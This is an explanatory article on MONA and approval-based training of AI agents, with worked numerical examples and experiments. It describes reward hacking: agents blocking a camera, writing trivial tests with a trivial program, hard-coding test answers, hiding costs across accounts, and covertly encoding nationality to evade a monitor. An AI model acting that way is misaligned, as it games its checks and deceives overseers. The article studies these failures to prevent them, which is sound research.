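# Training AI agents to submit plans for human approval

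## What it means to train an agent on approved plans

Training on approved plans is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an AI agent when an overseer judges its proposed plan, or its next step, to be a good idea. Developers more commonly reward agents for results, such as code that passes its tests, a customer's purchase, or a lower bill. AI safety researchers have discussed the approval-based alternative since 2014, mainly because an agent can score well on results in ways nobody intended. The best-specified version is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which a Google DeepMind team released in January 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML that year.

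### Agents, rewards and reward hacking

In this field, an agent is a system that acts repeatedly in an environment and receives a response after each action. Most current interest is in language-model agents, which connect a text-producing model to tools so that some of its text becomes a command, a database query or an email. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. In a language model, millions or billions of numerical weights encode the policy, and no programmer writes it by hand.

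Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the policy by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a scoring procedure assigns a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward actions more likely. The overseer is the person, group or model whose judgement becomes the reward. One complete attempt is an episode, which usually has many steps. A step is the agent's behaviour between two rewards or two responses from the environment. Ordinary RL maximises the total reward over the whole episode, so an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. The agent can therefore learn an opening that looks unpromising but leads to high reward forty moves later.

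Rewards rarely match what designers want in every case, and behaviour that exploits this mismatch is called reward hacking. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) divide it into two kinds. Single-step reward hacking is one undesired action that receives high reward. Their example is sycophancy, where user ratings teach a chatbot to tell people what they already believe. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy that earns high total reward only by combining two or more steps. They expect the multi-step kind to be much harder to catch because there are more possible sequences than single actions, an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, and a long sequence can lead into situations that no human has seen before.

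### One task, three ways to reward it

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill, the monthly charge for the servers and storage that it rents. The agent submits this plan:

1. Build a report that tracks the bill month by month.
2. Switch off servers that nobody has used for thirty days.
3. Move old files to cheaper storage.
4. Move the remaining workloads onto smaller machines.
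5. Sign a one-year contract for those machines in return for a discount.

The plan could work, but two of its steps could also combine to hide costs. In step 1, the agent might build a report that reads charges only from the company's main account, and in step 4 it might set up the new machines under a second account. The report would then show a steep fall in charges while the company paid roughly the same as before. Hiding the charges takes both steps, because every charge was in the main account before step 4, and a complete report would have included the second account. A simpler failure could happen in step 3 alone, if the agent deleted the backups instead of moving them. The report would show a large saving, and the problem might go unnoticed until someone needed a backup.

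If training scores the outcome, the agent carries out all five steps, and a month later it receives a reward proportional to the saving shown in the report. That reward reinforces every action in the episode. If the agent produced a narrow report, training makes narrow reports more likely, whether or not anyone understood why the number fell.

If training rewards approval of the whole plan, the overseer reads and scores the five lines before the agent acts, and next month's bill doesn't affect the score. Writing the plan is then the only step being trained. The overseer can mark the plan down if they ask which accounts the report will cover, but if they don't ask, they reward the flaw. Both halves of the two-account trick are now part of one rewarded action, so it is a single-step hack by the definitions above. Whether a hack counts as multi-step depends on where the steps begin and end.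 Because the score depends only on the plan's text, it also gives the agent no reason to follow the plan afterwards.

If the overseer approves each step in turn, the agent proposes step 1, the overseer scores how useful it looks for the rest of the job, and the agent carries it out and moves on. The designers must still decide whether the score for step 4 also counts when the algorithm adjusts the behaviour in step 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseer gives a complete report in step 1 a score of 0.7 and a narrow one 0.6, because the narrow one looks a little odd. Suppose also that the score for step 4, which includes the saving that the report shows, is 0.6 after a complete report and 1.0 after a narrow one. The narrow report then has the higher total, 1.6 against 1.3, so ordinary RL will move towards it. The complete report scores higher if only step 1 counts. MONA uses this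 second method, optimising each step only for its own reward, which includes the overseer's view of its long-term usefulness.

In this example, a mild preference for the complete report was enough, even though the overseer never detected the trick. David Lindner, one of the MONA authors, made a similar argument in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He said that the preparations for a multi-step hack tend to look strange, and that an overseer who merely finds them strange will score them below a normal alternative. Filan asked what happens when both look equally good. In that case, training doesn't push the model either way, and the result depends on what the model was inclined to do at the start. Lindner said he expects the good strategy to score at least somewhat higher in practice, but this prediction could be wrong for some overseers.

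### Approval as a reward and approval as a checkpoint

People can also approve plans after training is over. A company may require its finished agent to get a manager's approval before it deletes anything. At this approval checkpoint, the manager decides whether one particular action goes ahead, but the decision doesn't change the agent's learned policy. If the manager refuses to let the agent delete the backups in March, the agent may propose deleting them again in April, unless someone uses the refusal to train it further.

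An approval reward changes what the agent tends to propose, but doesn't itself block any plans. An agent trained on approval may run unsupervised in deployment, while one trained only on outcomes may need human approval at every step. Evidence about approval rewards therefore doesn't apply to approval checkpoints, or vice versa, without further argument. For example, we can't tell how many bad plans a busy manager will approve from an experiment in which an approval reward removed a hack. We also can't tell from a record of the manager's refusals how training on them would change the agent.

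### Where the idea and its names come from

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. At the time, most work on the safety of advanced AI assumed that an agent would have a goal and focused on how to choose a safe goal. Christiano's design evaluates actions rather than outcomes. *Abstract approval-direction*, his later restatement of the idea on Arbital, describes an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would consider best on reflection. In chess, such an agent would look for the move that its operator would think good, whereas a goal-directed agent would look for the move that wins. Christiano acknowledged that this limits the agent to acting on ideas that look good both to itself and to its overseer.

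His *Concrete approval-directed agents*, on Arbital, turns the idea into a procedure. A learning system, A, proposes an action, and 99 times in 100 the agent takes it. In the remaining case, a second system, B, may challenge the proposal. If B doesn't object, the action goes ahead. If B objects, the agent takes no action in that round, and a human operator studies a description of the proposed action. She gives A a payoff of plus or minus one, depending on whether the proposal seems good, and B gets a similar payoff for whether the challenge was appropriate. A then has to propose again. The operator can call on further approval-directed agents to find and weigh faults in the proposal. Nearly every action runs without a human having looked at it, so approval trains the agent but does little to screen its actions.

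Christiano based the proposal on three hopes. AI systems would have to be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. An operator with assistants would have to be able to evaluate a proposal as if she were as clever as the assistants. And the systems would have to be unable to learn ways of undermining the evaluation, such as finding useless actions that withstand criticism.

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, then at the research organisation Ought, made a broader case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, designers tune everything to improve a final result. At the other, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise each part. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope in the second way, because they understood the plan and the modules but could not test its deployment on earlier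 telescopes of the same kind. One of the paper's other examples resembles the cloud bill. An outcome-based business adviser learns from returns and favours decisions that look good in hindsight, whereas a process-based one imitates decisions that a supervisor judges good in advance, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools.

Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for preferring to train on process rather than outcomes. First, many important tasks, such as policy decisions or forecasts over decades, yield no outcome data in time to train on. Second, if a sufficiently capable system optimises an outcome measure, corrupting the measure will eventually be easier than doing the work. They also acknowledged that training a whole system end to end nearly always improves any one metric, and that end-to-end systems had already beaten structured ones in vision and language. They expected most real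 systems to fall somewhere between the two approaches.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up the idea later in 2022, citing the Ought post but mainly crediting Christiano. His version was different, and Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, needed many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to establish what Karnofsky meant. As Byrnes reconstructs it, the AI thinks in isolation, without internet access or human contact, and then proposes a step. For a small fraction of proposals, the trainers pause everything, judge the proposal without carrying it out, and update the model only for what it did since the previous step. The AI carries out its other proposals without interruption. Karnofsky includes the same provision in his own list in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, where with some probability the step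 is "simply executed, with no gradient" (the signal that changes the weights).

Process-based supervision in Karnofsky's sense allows the AI's thinking to remain opaque. An AI could brainstorm unobserved for five hours and then propose to send a certain email. On Byrnes's reading, this would not satisfy Stuhlmüller and Byun, whose argument relies on limiting how much happens out of sight. So by 2023 "process-based supervision" already referred to two different safeguards, one on how the AI reasons and one on which rewards can be applied to which actions.

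Lindner told Filan that MONA began as a study of process supervision and that its early phase consisted largely of working out what the competing terms meant. He did not claim that the ideas were new, though their formulation for language-model agents was. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah summarized the work in *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*. In the discussion under that summary, one author agreed that Byrnes had described the same idea, and traced it to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, who had worked on process supervision. Byrnes added "MONA" to the title of his post in September 2025.

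The meaning of "process supervision" had also changed. According to Lindner, some people once used it, or more often "process-based supervision", for exactly what MONA does. The term then came to refer more to feedback on individual steps, regardless of how the algorithm uses that feedback. For reasoning models, he said, people now typically use it to mean rewarding each step and still optimising the sum. In the cloud-bill example, the narrow report scores higher under that method, by 1.6 to 1.3. The term had merged two questions: whether the overseer judges steps or results, and whether later rewards flow back to earlier actions. Readers who see "process supervision" in a recent paper should assume that later rewards do flow back unless the paper rules it out. Lindner expected the meaning of "MONA" to drift too, in about two years.

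### Judging a plan and devising one

The approach rests on the hope that people can recognise a good plan more easily than they can devise one. If so, an agent that learns from their approval can surpass them, because it can search through many proposals while they only have to judge which are better. Lindner's evidence is that he often reads a student's research proposal and sees at once that someone should do it, though he would not have thought of it himself.

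A harder case comes from Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, which learned from a perfectly specified reward, played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues describe the move as baffling to top players and brilliant in retrospect, and use it as an example of a strategy whose value no human overseer could have predicted. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is weaker than it looks. He said the commentators found the move unusual but seemed to grasp it once they saw it, though they could not tell that it was the best move available. Some openings discovered by Go programs fit the argument better, since they look bad until someone plays them out ten moves further. Christiano gave 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, the example of an AI that proposes to build a particle accelerator a certain way and justifies it with a physics argument the overseer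 can't understand. The overseer can approve the plan and see what happens, or refuse and give up many of the things the AI could have done.

The corresponding worry is that this kind of training teaches an AI to propose steps that look better to people than they are. Byrnes thinks it does. He expects the AI's explanations to grow more elaborate over time, then subtly manipulative, and to become plain disinformation wherever auditors can't check them. He still considers this much less dangerous than an AI that learns to seize resources in the world. Farquhar and colleagues similarly assume that single steps are easier to evaluate than long sequences, and that hacks confined to a single step usually do less harm. A company might want evidence for both assumptions, since a single step that looks good in a plan could still destroy its backups.

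## Setting the training objective and the size of a step

Designers choose the training objective, which defines which rewards count when the algorithm adjusts each action. Farquhar and colleagues define MONA by comparing three objectives that differ in only a term or two. Those terms determine whether training pushes an agent towards a trick whose reward comes several steps later.

### The three objectives

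Call the situation at step i the state, sᵢ, and the action that the agent takes there aᵢ. The reward for that action in that state is r(sᵢ, aᵢ). Ordinary RL looks for the policy that makes the following sum as large as possible:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

The sum continues to T, the last step of the episode. E is the expected value, an average over all the ways the rest of the episode could go, including the agent's own later choices. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later adds 0.729. The bracketed part measures how good a position the action leads to, and it is why ordinary RL produces agents that plan ahead.

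The purely myopic objective drops the bracket:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Setting γ to 0 has the same effect. An agent trained this way learns to choose the action with the highest immediate reward, which is sometimes good enough. In most tasks, though, the early steps bring no reward by themselves, so the agent gets no guidance on them.

MONA keeps the bracket out and adds a second reward for the same step:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

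Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, which the environment gives at that step. The approval reward, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the episode. Lindner told Filan (2025) that the immediate reward is often zero until a result arrives, so the approval reward guides the agent on most steps. Designers can also use a single score that covers both.

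In their summary post, Farquhar and colleagues call training the agent to maximize future rewards "foresight-via-optimization" and training it on the overseer's approval "foresight-via-reward". With future rewards, the agent can learn any sequence of actions that ends in high reward, even if no one could have explained it beforehand. With approval, it learns to prepare for the future only in ways that the overseer expected to be useful. The agent may still work faster or on a larger scale than the overseer, or think of a new strategy and explain why it would work.

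### One training update

The earlier cloud-bill example has enough numbers to work through one update. The agent has tried the job once with a complete report and once with a narrow one. For simplicity, the calculation includes only steps 1 and 4 and sets γ to 1.

| | Complete report | Narrow report |
|---|---|---|
| Score for step 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Score for step 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL: credit to step 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
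| Compared with the average of 1.45 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| MONA: credit to step 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Compared with the average of 0.65 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

A policy-gradient algorithm, the usual kind for language models, first runs the current policy and stores every state, action and reward. It then calculates the credit for each action and compares it with what the agent normally achieves. It changes the weights so that actions with above-average credit become more likely and the others less likely. Under ordinary RL, this update makes the narrow report more likely.

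Farquhar and colleagues implement MONA by editing the stored record before the algorithm assigns credit. They split each episode into one-step episodes, add the approval reward if the recorded score doesn't already include it, and then run the standard update. The algorithm then has no later reward to add to an action's credit. Step 1 therefore gets no credit for the 1.0 reward from step 4, and the complete report becomes more likely.

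The reward of 1.0 still affects step 4, where it reinforces whatever the agent did when a narrow report already existed. An agent trained with MONA can therefore learn to benefit from an existing narrow report, but it gets no extra reward in step 1 for writing one.

### Camera Dropbox with numbers

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective most closely in Camera Dropbox, a small simulated world they adapted from a 2015 toy model by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around a grid, usually four squares by four, and pushes two boxes. The bottom-left corner has a hole. A camera beyond the right end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, or after 50 steps if it never does.

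The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent gets a reward of 1 for every box it puts there. The agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push the blocking box in as well. The camera represents any sensor or check that an agent could interfere with.

Suppose that every step that doesn't put a box in the hole has a reward of −0.01, and that γ is 1. The path lengths are illustrative and don't come from the paper. An intended path of 6 steps has five ordinary steps and one that scores, so it returns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. A path of 15 steps that blocks the camera and scores twice returns 2 − 0.13 = 1.87. (The paper applies the 0.01 penalty to scoring steps too, which would make the totals 0.94 and 1.85.) The researchers also defined an ideal reward that the agent never sees, which gives −1 instead of +1 for each extra box. Under it, the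 15-step path returns −0.13.

The agent can first move towards the hole or towards the camera. Neither move scores, so each has an immediate reward of −0.01. For the approval reward, the researchers calculated how much reward a policy that behaves as intended would collect from the next state onward. After a move towards the hole, this policy has five steps left, worth 0.96. After a move towards the camera, it has to come back, so it has eight steps left, worth 0.93.

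| First move | Ordinary RL | Purely myopic | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the hole | 0.95 | −0.01 | −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95 |
| Towards the camera | 1.87 | −0.01 | −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92 |

The agent trained with ordinary RL moves towards the camera, and the agent trained with MONA moves towards the hole. The purely myopic agent has no basis for choosing between the two moves. The approval reward contains no information about the trick. It is lower for the move towards the camera only because that move wastes three steps when the job needs one box.

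Lindner confirmed to Filan that this approval counts the faulty reward, which is given for every box. It still favours the right move because it is calculated as if a policy that never pushes in a second box will finish the job. If the approval came from a policy that exploits the camera, the first move towards the camera would score −0.01 + 1.88 = 1.87, and MONA would learn the hack. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval equals the value of the best possible policy for the observed reward, MONA also finds a best policy for that reward. They offer this as proof that MONA can in principle solve any task, but when the reward is faulty, the best policy for it may be a hack.

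MONA also provably earns at least as much observed reward as the expert policy behind the approval. At each state, the agent picks the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the value of letting the expert continue from there. The expert's own action is one of the options, so the agent's choice can't be worse, and a standard theorem extends this from one state to the whole episode. Unlike imitation, which would only match the expert, MONA can also do better. The result assumes perfect optimisation and an approval score that accurately reflects what the expert would achieve.

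### Which incentives remain

Theorem 3.1 in the paper states which parts of the future an agent still has an incentive to control. Its proof uses a causal influence diagram, whose points represent decisions, states of the world, and the rewards that the agent's training maximises. Arrows run from each point to those it affects. Tom Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2021 that an agent with one decision has an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to a reward.

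Under ordinary RL, action i affects the next state and, through it, every later state in the episode. Each state affects its own reward, and all these rewards count for action i, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for that step count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two and the state directly after its action. The action still affects later states and rewards, but those effects don't change either of the rewards that count.

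The agent thus still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. In the cloud-bill job, the agent can gain in step 1 by making its report look more useful to its scorer than it is, but not by preparing to mislead whoever scores step 4.

The proof depends on the diagram matching the training set-up. If the overseer waited a month and scored step 1 by looking at the bill, the diagram would need arrows from the later states back to the approval for step 1, and by the same criterion the agent would again have an incentive to control those states. This is why the approval must not depend on what the plan eventually leads to.

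The overseer may still see the immediate result of a step, since the diagram includes the state directly after the action. When a commenter asked how MONA would apply to an agent that uses a computer, a reply under the post by Farquhar and colleagues recommended showing the overseer the screen that each action produces. In the reply's example, an agent booking a restaurant table clicks on the menu by mistake. An overseer who sees the menu open can approve going back as the next step.

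The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates, and a trained agent may do things that its training never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that reasons about its own goals during a task and picks a single action that commits it to a long-term course. The myopic objective doesn't reward this, but the kind of agent that does well in training might still be inclined to do it. Each step towards a harmful result might also look best to the overseer when it comes up. Farquhar and colleagues don't expect either outcome by default, but they say the method has no guarantees.

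### Looking more than one step ahead

Designers can choose an optimisation horizon of M steps, between one step and the whole episode. The objective then adds up the immediate rewards for the next M steps and uses approval to account for everything after them. Lowering γ would also make an agent more short-sighted, but the weight on distant rewards would shrink gradually and never reach zero. M-step myopia counts rewards within the window almost in full and gives later rewards no direct weight.

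The formula printed in the paper does not reduce to the MONA objective, which uses the reward and the approval for the same step. In both the first version and the April 2025 revision, the formula adds the immediate rewards for steps i to i + M and the approval for step i + M + 1. Setting M to 1 gives two immediate rewards and the approval for a third action, and setting M to 0 gives the reward for the current step and the approval for the next one. A corrected formula would add the immediate rewards for steps i to i + M − 1 and the approval for the last of those steps, which reduces to MONA when M = 1.

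The paper's appendix describes the gridworld method differently. It uses value iteration, which works out how much each state is worth by looking one step further ahead on each pass. The researchers start with every state worth zero, make M passes, and let the agent choose the action that looks best after the last pass. Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and setting it to the full length of the episode gives ordinary RL. The researchers add the approval to the reward, but the appendix doesn't specify whether they do this once or at every step in the window. If every step earned its own approval, an agent with a two-step window that was one push away from scoring would get 1.99 for waiting one step and then pushing, but 1 for pushing straight away. Anyone who adapts the method should check this detail in the gridworld code, which Farquhar and colleagues have published as a reference implementation.

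Longer windows also let rewards outside the window affect an action's score indirectly. With M = 2, the score for step 1 depends on what the agent will do in step 2, and the reward for step 3 helps to train step 2, so the reward for step 3 can change the score for step 1. The researchers think this indirect influence is probably less dangerous than optimising for the later reward directly, but hard to predict.

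The Camera Dropbox experiments varied the horizon M from 1 to 50. With accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box when M was 1 and began to block the camera as M grew. The change came at a smaller M from some starting positions than from others, because the horizon has to stretch from the preparation to the payoff. In the illustrative 15-step path, if the second box drops on step 15, a 14-step window includes the reward for only one box. Its return is 0.87, which is worse than the 0.95 for the intended path. The approval can't make up the difference, because the intended policy would leave the second box alone. A 15-step window includes the full return of 1.87.

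A larger grid lengthened both the intended path and the hack, and the pattern stayed the same. The researchers also built a version with four partly see-through boxes, where the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned the hack. Designers of a real system wouldn't know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to use a low estimate.

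### When the approval is unreliable

The clean result has a weakness, because designers who already had a policy that solved the task perfectly could copy it and wouldn't need MONA. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added normally distributed errors with a mean of zero to the approval. In one comparison the standard deviation was 0.9, which is 30 times the difference of 0.03 between the two first moves in the worked example. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the better move would get the higher score only about 51% of the time.

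With approval this poor, an agent that looks one step ahead is incompetent. A longer horizon helps because the agent then takes into account the real reward for a box. Even with large errors, the researchers found horizons at which the agent did the job and didn't block the camera. Lindner told Filan the workable range was something like 5 to 15 steps. More noise raises the lower end of this range, because the agent needs to look further ahead to make up for the bad approval. The upper end hardly moves, since the hack takes as many steps as before.

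When approval was removed in this gridworld, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task. But it avoided the hack better with no approval than with very noisy approval.

Lindner said that the noise did much less damage than he had expected. Filan objected that people's mistakes follow patterns and aren't random. Lindner agreed that random noise is a fairly mild test, because a dangerous strategy tends to be subtle, so random errors are unlikely to lead an agent into it. A consistent bias towards the preparations for a hack would be more worrying. In the worked example, an overseer who always overrated moves towards the camera by 0.04 would reverse the ranking. Lindner doesn't expect biases to coincide with hacks in this way, but he called it an open question.

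These experiments used value iteration, which calculates the best policy directly. The researchers repeated the comparison with a small neural network and PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm. Over ten trials of each method, agents trained with MONA settled on one box, and agents trained with ordinary RL settled on blocking the camera. The researchers then started MONA training from a network that already blocked the camera every time. The network unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it had taken to learn the task from scratch with MONA. In the earlier trials, MONA could have succeeded just by steering the agent away from ever trying the hack. Here the agent was already using it, so the change in incentives must have removed it.

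A shorter horizon does not always make an agent safer at the expense of capability. The paper has a counterexample for capability, and Lindner gave Filan the approximate numbers. One path gives rewards of +1, then −10, then +100, for a total of 91. The other gives −1, then +10, then −100, for a total of −91. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the good path because +1 beats −1. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9 and picks the bad one. An agent that looks three steps ahead sees the full totals and picks the good path again.

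Safety has the same problem. If the early steps of a long hack happen to score well on their own, a short-sighted agent can take them by accident and then find the payoff within its window. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for the hack, and very unlikely in realistic settings. But their argument rests on intuition, and Lindner said the team found no assumptions they were happy with that would let them prove it.

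### Choosing the size of a step

All these results assume a given step size. In the gridworld, a step is one square. In other settings, designers could use one reply in a conversation, one request to a website, or an hour of work. Lindner pointed out that developers typically optimise one reply at a time when they train chatbots on human ratings, so that training is already close to MONA. For a research agent, he suggested judging whether its approach is good after about an hour of work, instead of scoring the result after a day.

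A larger step gives the agent more room both to find good strategies and to mislead the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than the smallest step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Lindner, explaining the rule to Filan, adds that the agent shouldn't be able to set up anything within a step that people couldn't recover from. The smaller limit applies, so a day of database work is too long a step if the agent could delete the company's records in the first minute, even if an overseer could judge the whole day's work accurately.

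To find these limits, designers need to work out what the agent could damage and how quickly. They also need to test how accurately their overseers judge steps of different lengths, for instance by giving them work with known faults. Better tools for the overseer, including help from other AI systems, could make longer steps safe to judge. More capable agents need shorter steps, because they can do more in the same time. The paper warns that for strongly superhuman systems the safe step may be very short, and that nobody may know how short. Filan noted that for some problems, such as flattery, an AI could corrupt the overseer's judgement almost at once.

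Steps can also be too small. The reply about computer-using agents suggested that if one action is only a click, each step should contain perhaps a hundred actions. An overseer can often judge whether an agent has filled in a form properly, but may learn very little from a single click.

Shorter steps won't help with a harm that takes only one command, such as deleting the backups. Designers have to deal with such actions separately, for instance by removing the agent's permission to permanently delete files.

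At the other extreme, the overseer scores a whole plan as a single step. Suppose the Camera Dropbox agent listed all its moves in advance, and the overseer gave the list one score before the agent moved. Ordinary RL and MONA would then have the same objective, because an episode with only one step has no later rewards to leave out. If the overseer scored each list by the reward it would collect, the 15-move hack would get 1.87 and the intended path 0.95. To reject the hack, the overseer would have to notice that one of the moves blocks the camera and understand why that matters. When judging one move at a time, the overseer only had to see that going towards the camera was a detour.

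The number of options grows quickly too. If the agent can move in four directions, an overseer who scores single moves has four possibilities to judge, but there are about a billion possible lists of 15 moves. Training will favour whichever lists the overseer overrates most. As with the two-account trick in the cloud-bill plan, MONA does not protect against a hack that fits inside one approved list.

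## What training experiments show about behaviour and capability

Besides using a gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks. In one, it wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. In the other, it summarised a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan. Each episode had two steps, the minimum for a multi-step hack.

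Ordinary RL and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary RL counted the second step's reward towards the first step. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the rewards were counted, not from better feedback. The first step's reward served as the approval because it was based on preparatory work, not the final result.

### Writing tests and then code

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. Developers who have good tests can reward an agent for passing them. This experiment models developers who lack good tests and rely on the agent to write the ones they will later use to evaluate its work.

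The agent reads a short Python problem, such as reducing each run of repeated items in a list to a single item, and writes ten tests. A second copy of the same model, with fixed weights, rates each test. A test gets 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 if neither does. The agent's reward for the tests is mainly their average rating. The agent then writes the program, and its reward for the code is the fraction of its own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

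The rating instructions don't include checking whether the tests cover the whole problem. Agents trained with ordinary RL learned to write the same test over and over, checking that an empty list gives back an empty list, and then submit a program that always returns an empty list. Every test is correct, and the program passes them all.

The researchers used 649 of their 1,149 problems for training and the other 500 for evaluation. Each problem had ten to twenty good tests that weren't used to calculate the reward. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary RL agents ended with the higher measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on the good tests. The paper plots these scores over about 1,500 training steps but doesn't give the final values, so the ranking is better supported than the size of the gap. The researchers also confirmed that agents tried the hack during training under both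 methods, though the MONA agents didn't adopt it.

The reward weights help explain why. The program that returns an empty list is about 35 characters long and loses 0.07 for length, while a proper solution of 150 characters loses 0.30. If the rater finds the repetitive tests odd and gives them 0.5 instead of 1, the agent's reward falls by only 0.05 after weighting.

| | Thorough tests, proper program | Repetitive tests, trivial program |
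|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward for tests | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reward for code | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 |
| Credit to the tests under ordinary RL | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Credit to the tests under MONA | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In this illustration, ordinary RL favours the repetitive tests even though the proper program passes every test. MONA favours the thorough tests, but only because the rater rates them slightly higher.

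Filan asked Lindner why a MONA agent wouldn't also write trivial tests, since they are correct and the shortest to write. Lindner replied that the rater was probably the main reason. The team had told it to check correctness, but he thinks it was also somewhat biased towards more comprehensive tests. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they describe the final score as the "overall quality and effectiveness" of the tests. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone, but Lindner expects MONA would still avoid the hack, because the model wouldn't start out writing trivial tests and training wouldn't push it towards them. He agreed that adding a reward for simplicity could change the result.

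Lindner responds that both methods used the same rater and only ordinary RL produced the hack. He also thinks a rater with a vague preference for thorough tests is a fair model of a human reviewer, who would find ten identical tests strange without knowing what they were for. This is a good defence of the comparison between the methods, but it doesn't show how MONA would behave with a rater that had no such preference, or one that liked short tests.

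Google had already tuned Gemini heavily on coding, so further training had little to improve. Farquhar and colleagues therefore told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, then trained it from that lower starting point. They believe the prompt subtly affected what the model tried and learned. They report that without it, ordinary RL still led to the hack, while MONA avoided the hack but taught the agent nothing new. The improvement under MONA therefore depends on the prompt, and some of it may be the return of a skill that the prompt had suppressed.

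MONA also left the agent free to cheat within the second step. Some agents wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that this happened more often under ordinary RL, for reasons he didn't know, but that MONA isn't meant to prevent it. The penalty for long code prevented it. Ten special cases of 40 characters each would incur a penalty of 0.80, against 0.30 for the 150-character solution. This remedy worked because the designers knew about the trick and could penalise it. The same penalty favoured the one-line program, so a fix for a single-step hack can strengthen the incentive for a multi-step one.

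### Deciding on loans without using nationality

The loan task models an agent that seems to follow a rule while breaking it. The designers want decisions that ignore nationality, but they train on data in which nationality always predicts the correct decision. A program generated the applications and labelled each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise. It then reversed a random 30% of these labels, so cash flow predicts the correct decision only 70% of the time. Finally, it assigned each applicant a nationality based on the label alone. In the paper's example, a Welsh applicant should get the loan and an otherwise identical English applicant should not.

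The agent first reads the application and summarises the relevant facts. A monitor, again a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, rates from 0 to 10 how much the summary mentions or hints at nationality, and the agent loses 0.1 reward for each point. In the second step, the agent sees only its own summary and answers "accept" or "reject". It gets +1 if the answer matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

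An agent with no information about nationality can average at most 0.4 on these decisions, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1). Over five runs of each method, the MONA agents scored close to 0.4 and the ordinary RL agents scored above it. Both kinds of agent kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second step was based only on the summary, so the ordinary RL agents must have conveyed nationality in the summary in a way the monitor didn't detect.

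The researchers checked this by changing the nationality on each application while keeping all the other facts and the correct decision the same. The reward of an agent that relied entirely on nationality would fall from +1 to −1, and the reward of one that ignored it would stay the same. The ordinary RL agents' reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' reward hardly changed.

The monitor's penalty was part of the reward throughout, so ordinary RL trained the agents both to satisfy the monitor and to pass on nationality. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers who include a monitor's verdict in the reward shouldn't use ordinary RL over the whole episode unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. As far as they know, theirs was the first demonstration of such encoding in a standard RL set-up for language-model agents. In earlier experiments, researchers had generally suggested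 the scheme to the model or used less common training methods.

MONA still rewards the second step for correct decisions, so the agent has a reason to look for traces of nationality in the summary. Filan suggested that such traces might arise by accident, for instance if the model wrote slightly differently about Welsh applicants, and asked why the agent hadn't learned to use them. Lindner guessed that the training wasn't strong enough or that the model was poor at decoding, and said that harder optimisation might still produce the behaviour. He added that a single fact with two possible values is much more likely to leak by accident than a complicated message. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a stronger model trained with MONA would use nationality.

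The monitor also gave the agent no reason to write a useful summary, and a blank page would have passed. When Filan asked why the summaries were good enough for the second step, Lindner said the applications contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit. The agent could therefore repeat nearly everything. So this task tests whether cutting off later rewards removes the hack, but barely tests whether an overseer's approval can teach an agent to prepare well for a later step.

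### Measured reward and real performance

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary RL, because only ordinary RL maximises the total. In the coding task, the agent's own tests determined most of the measured reward, and training harder on them made the programs worse. MONA produced better programs because it relied less on this faulty measure. If the researchers had used the good tests as the reward, writing trivial tests would have gained the agent nothing, and there would be little reason to expect MONA to do better.

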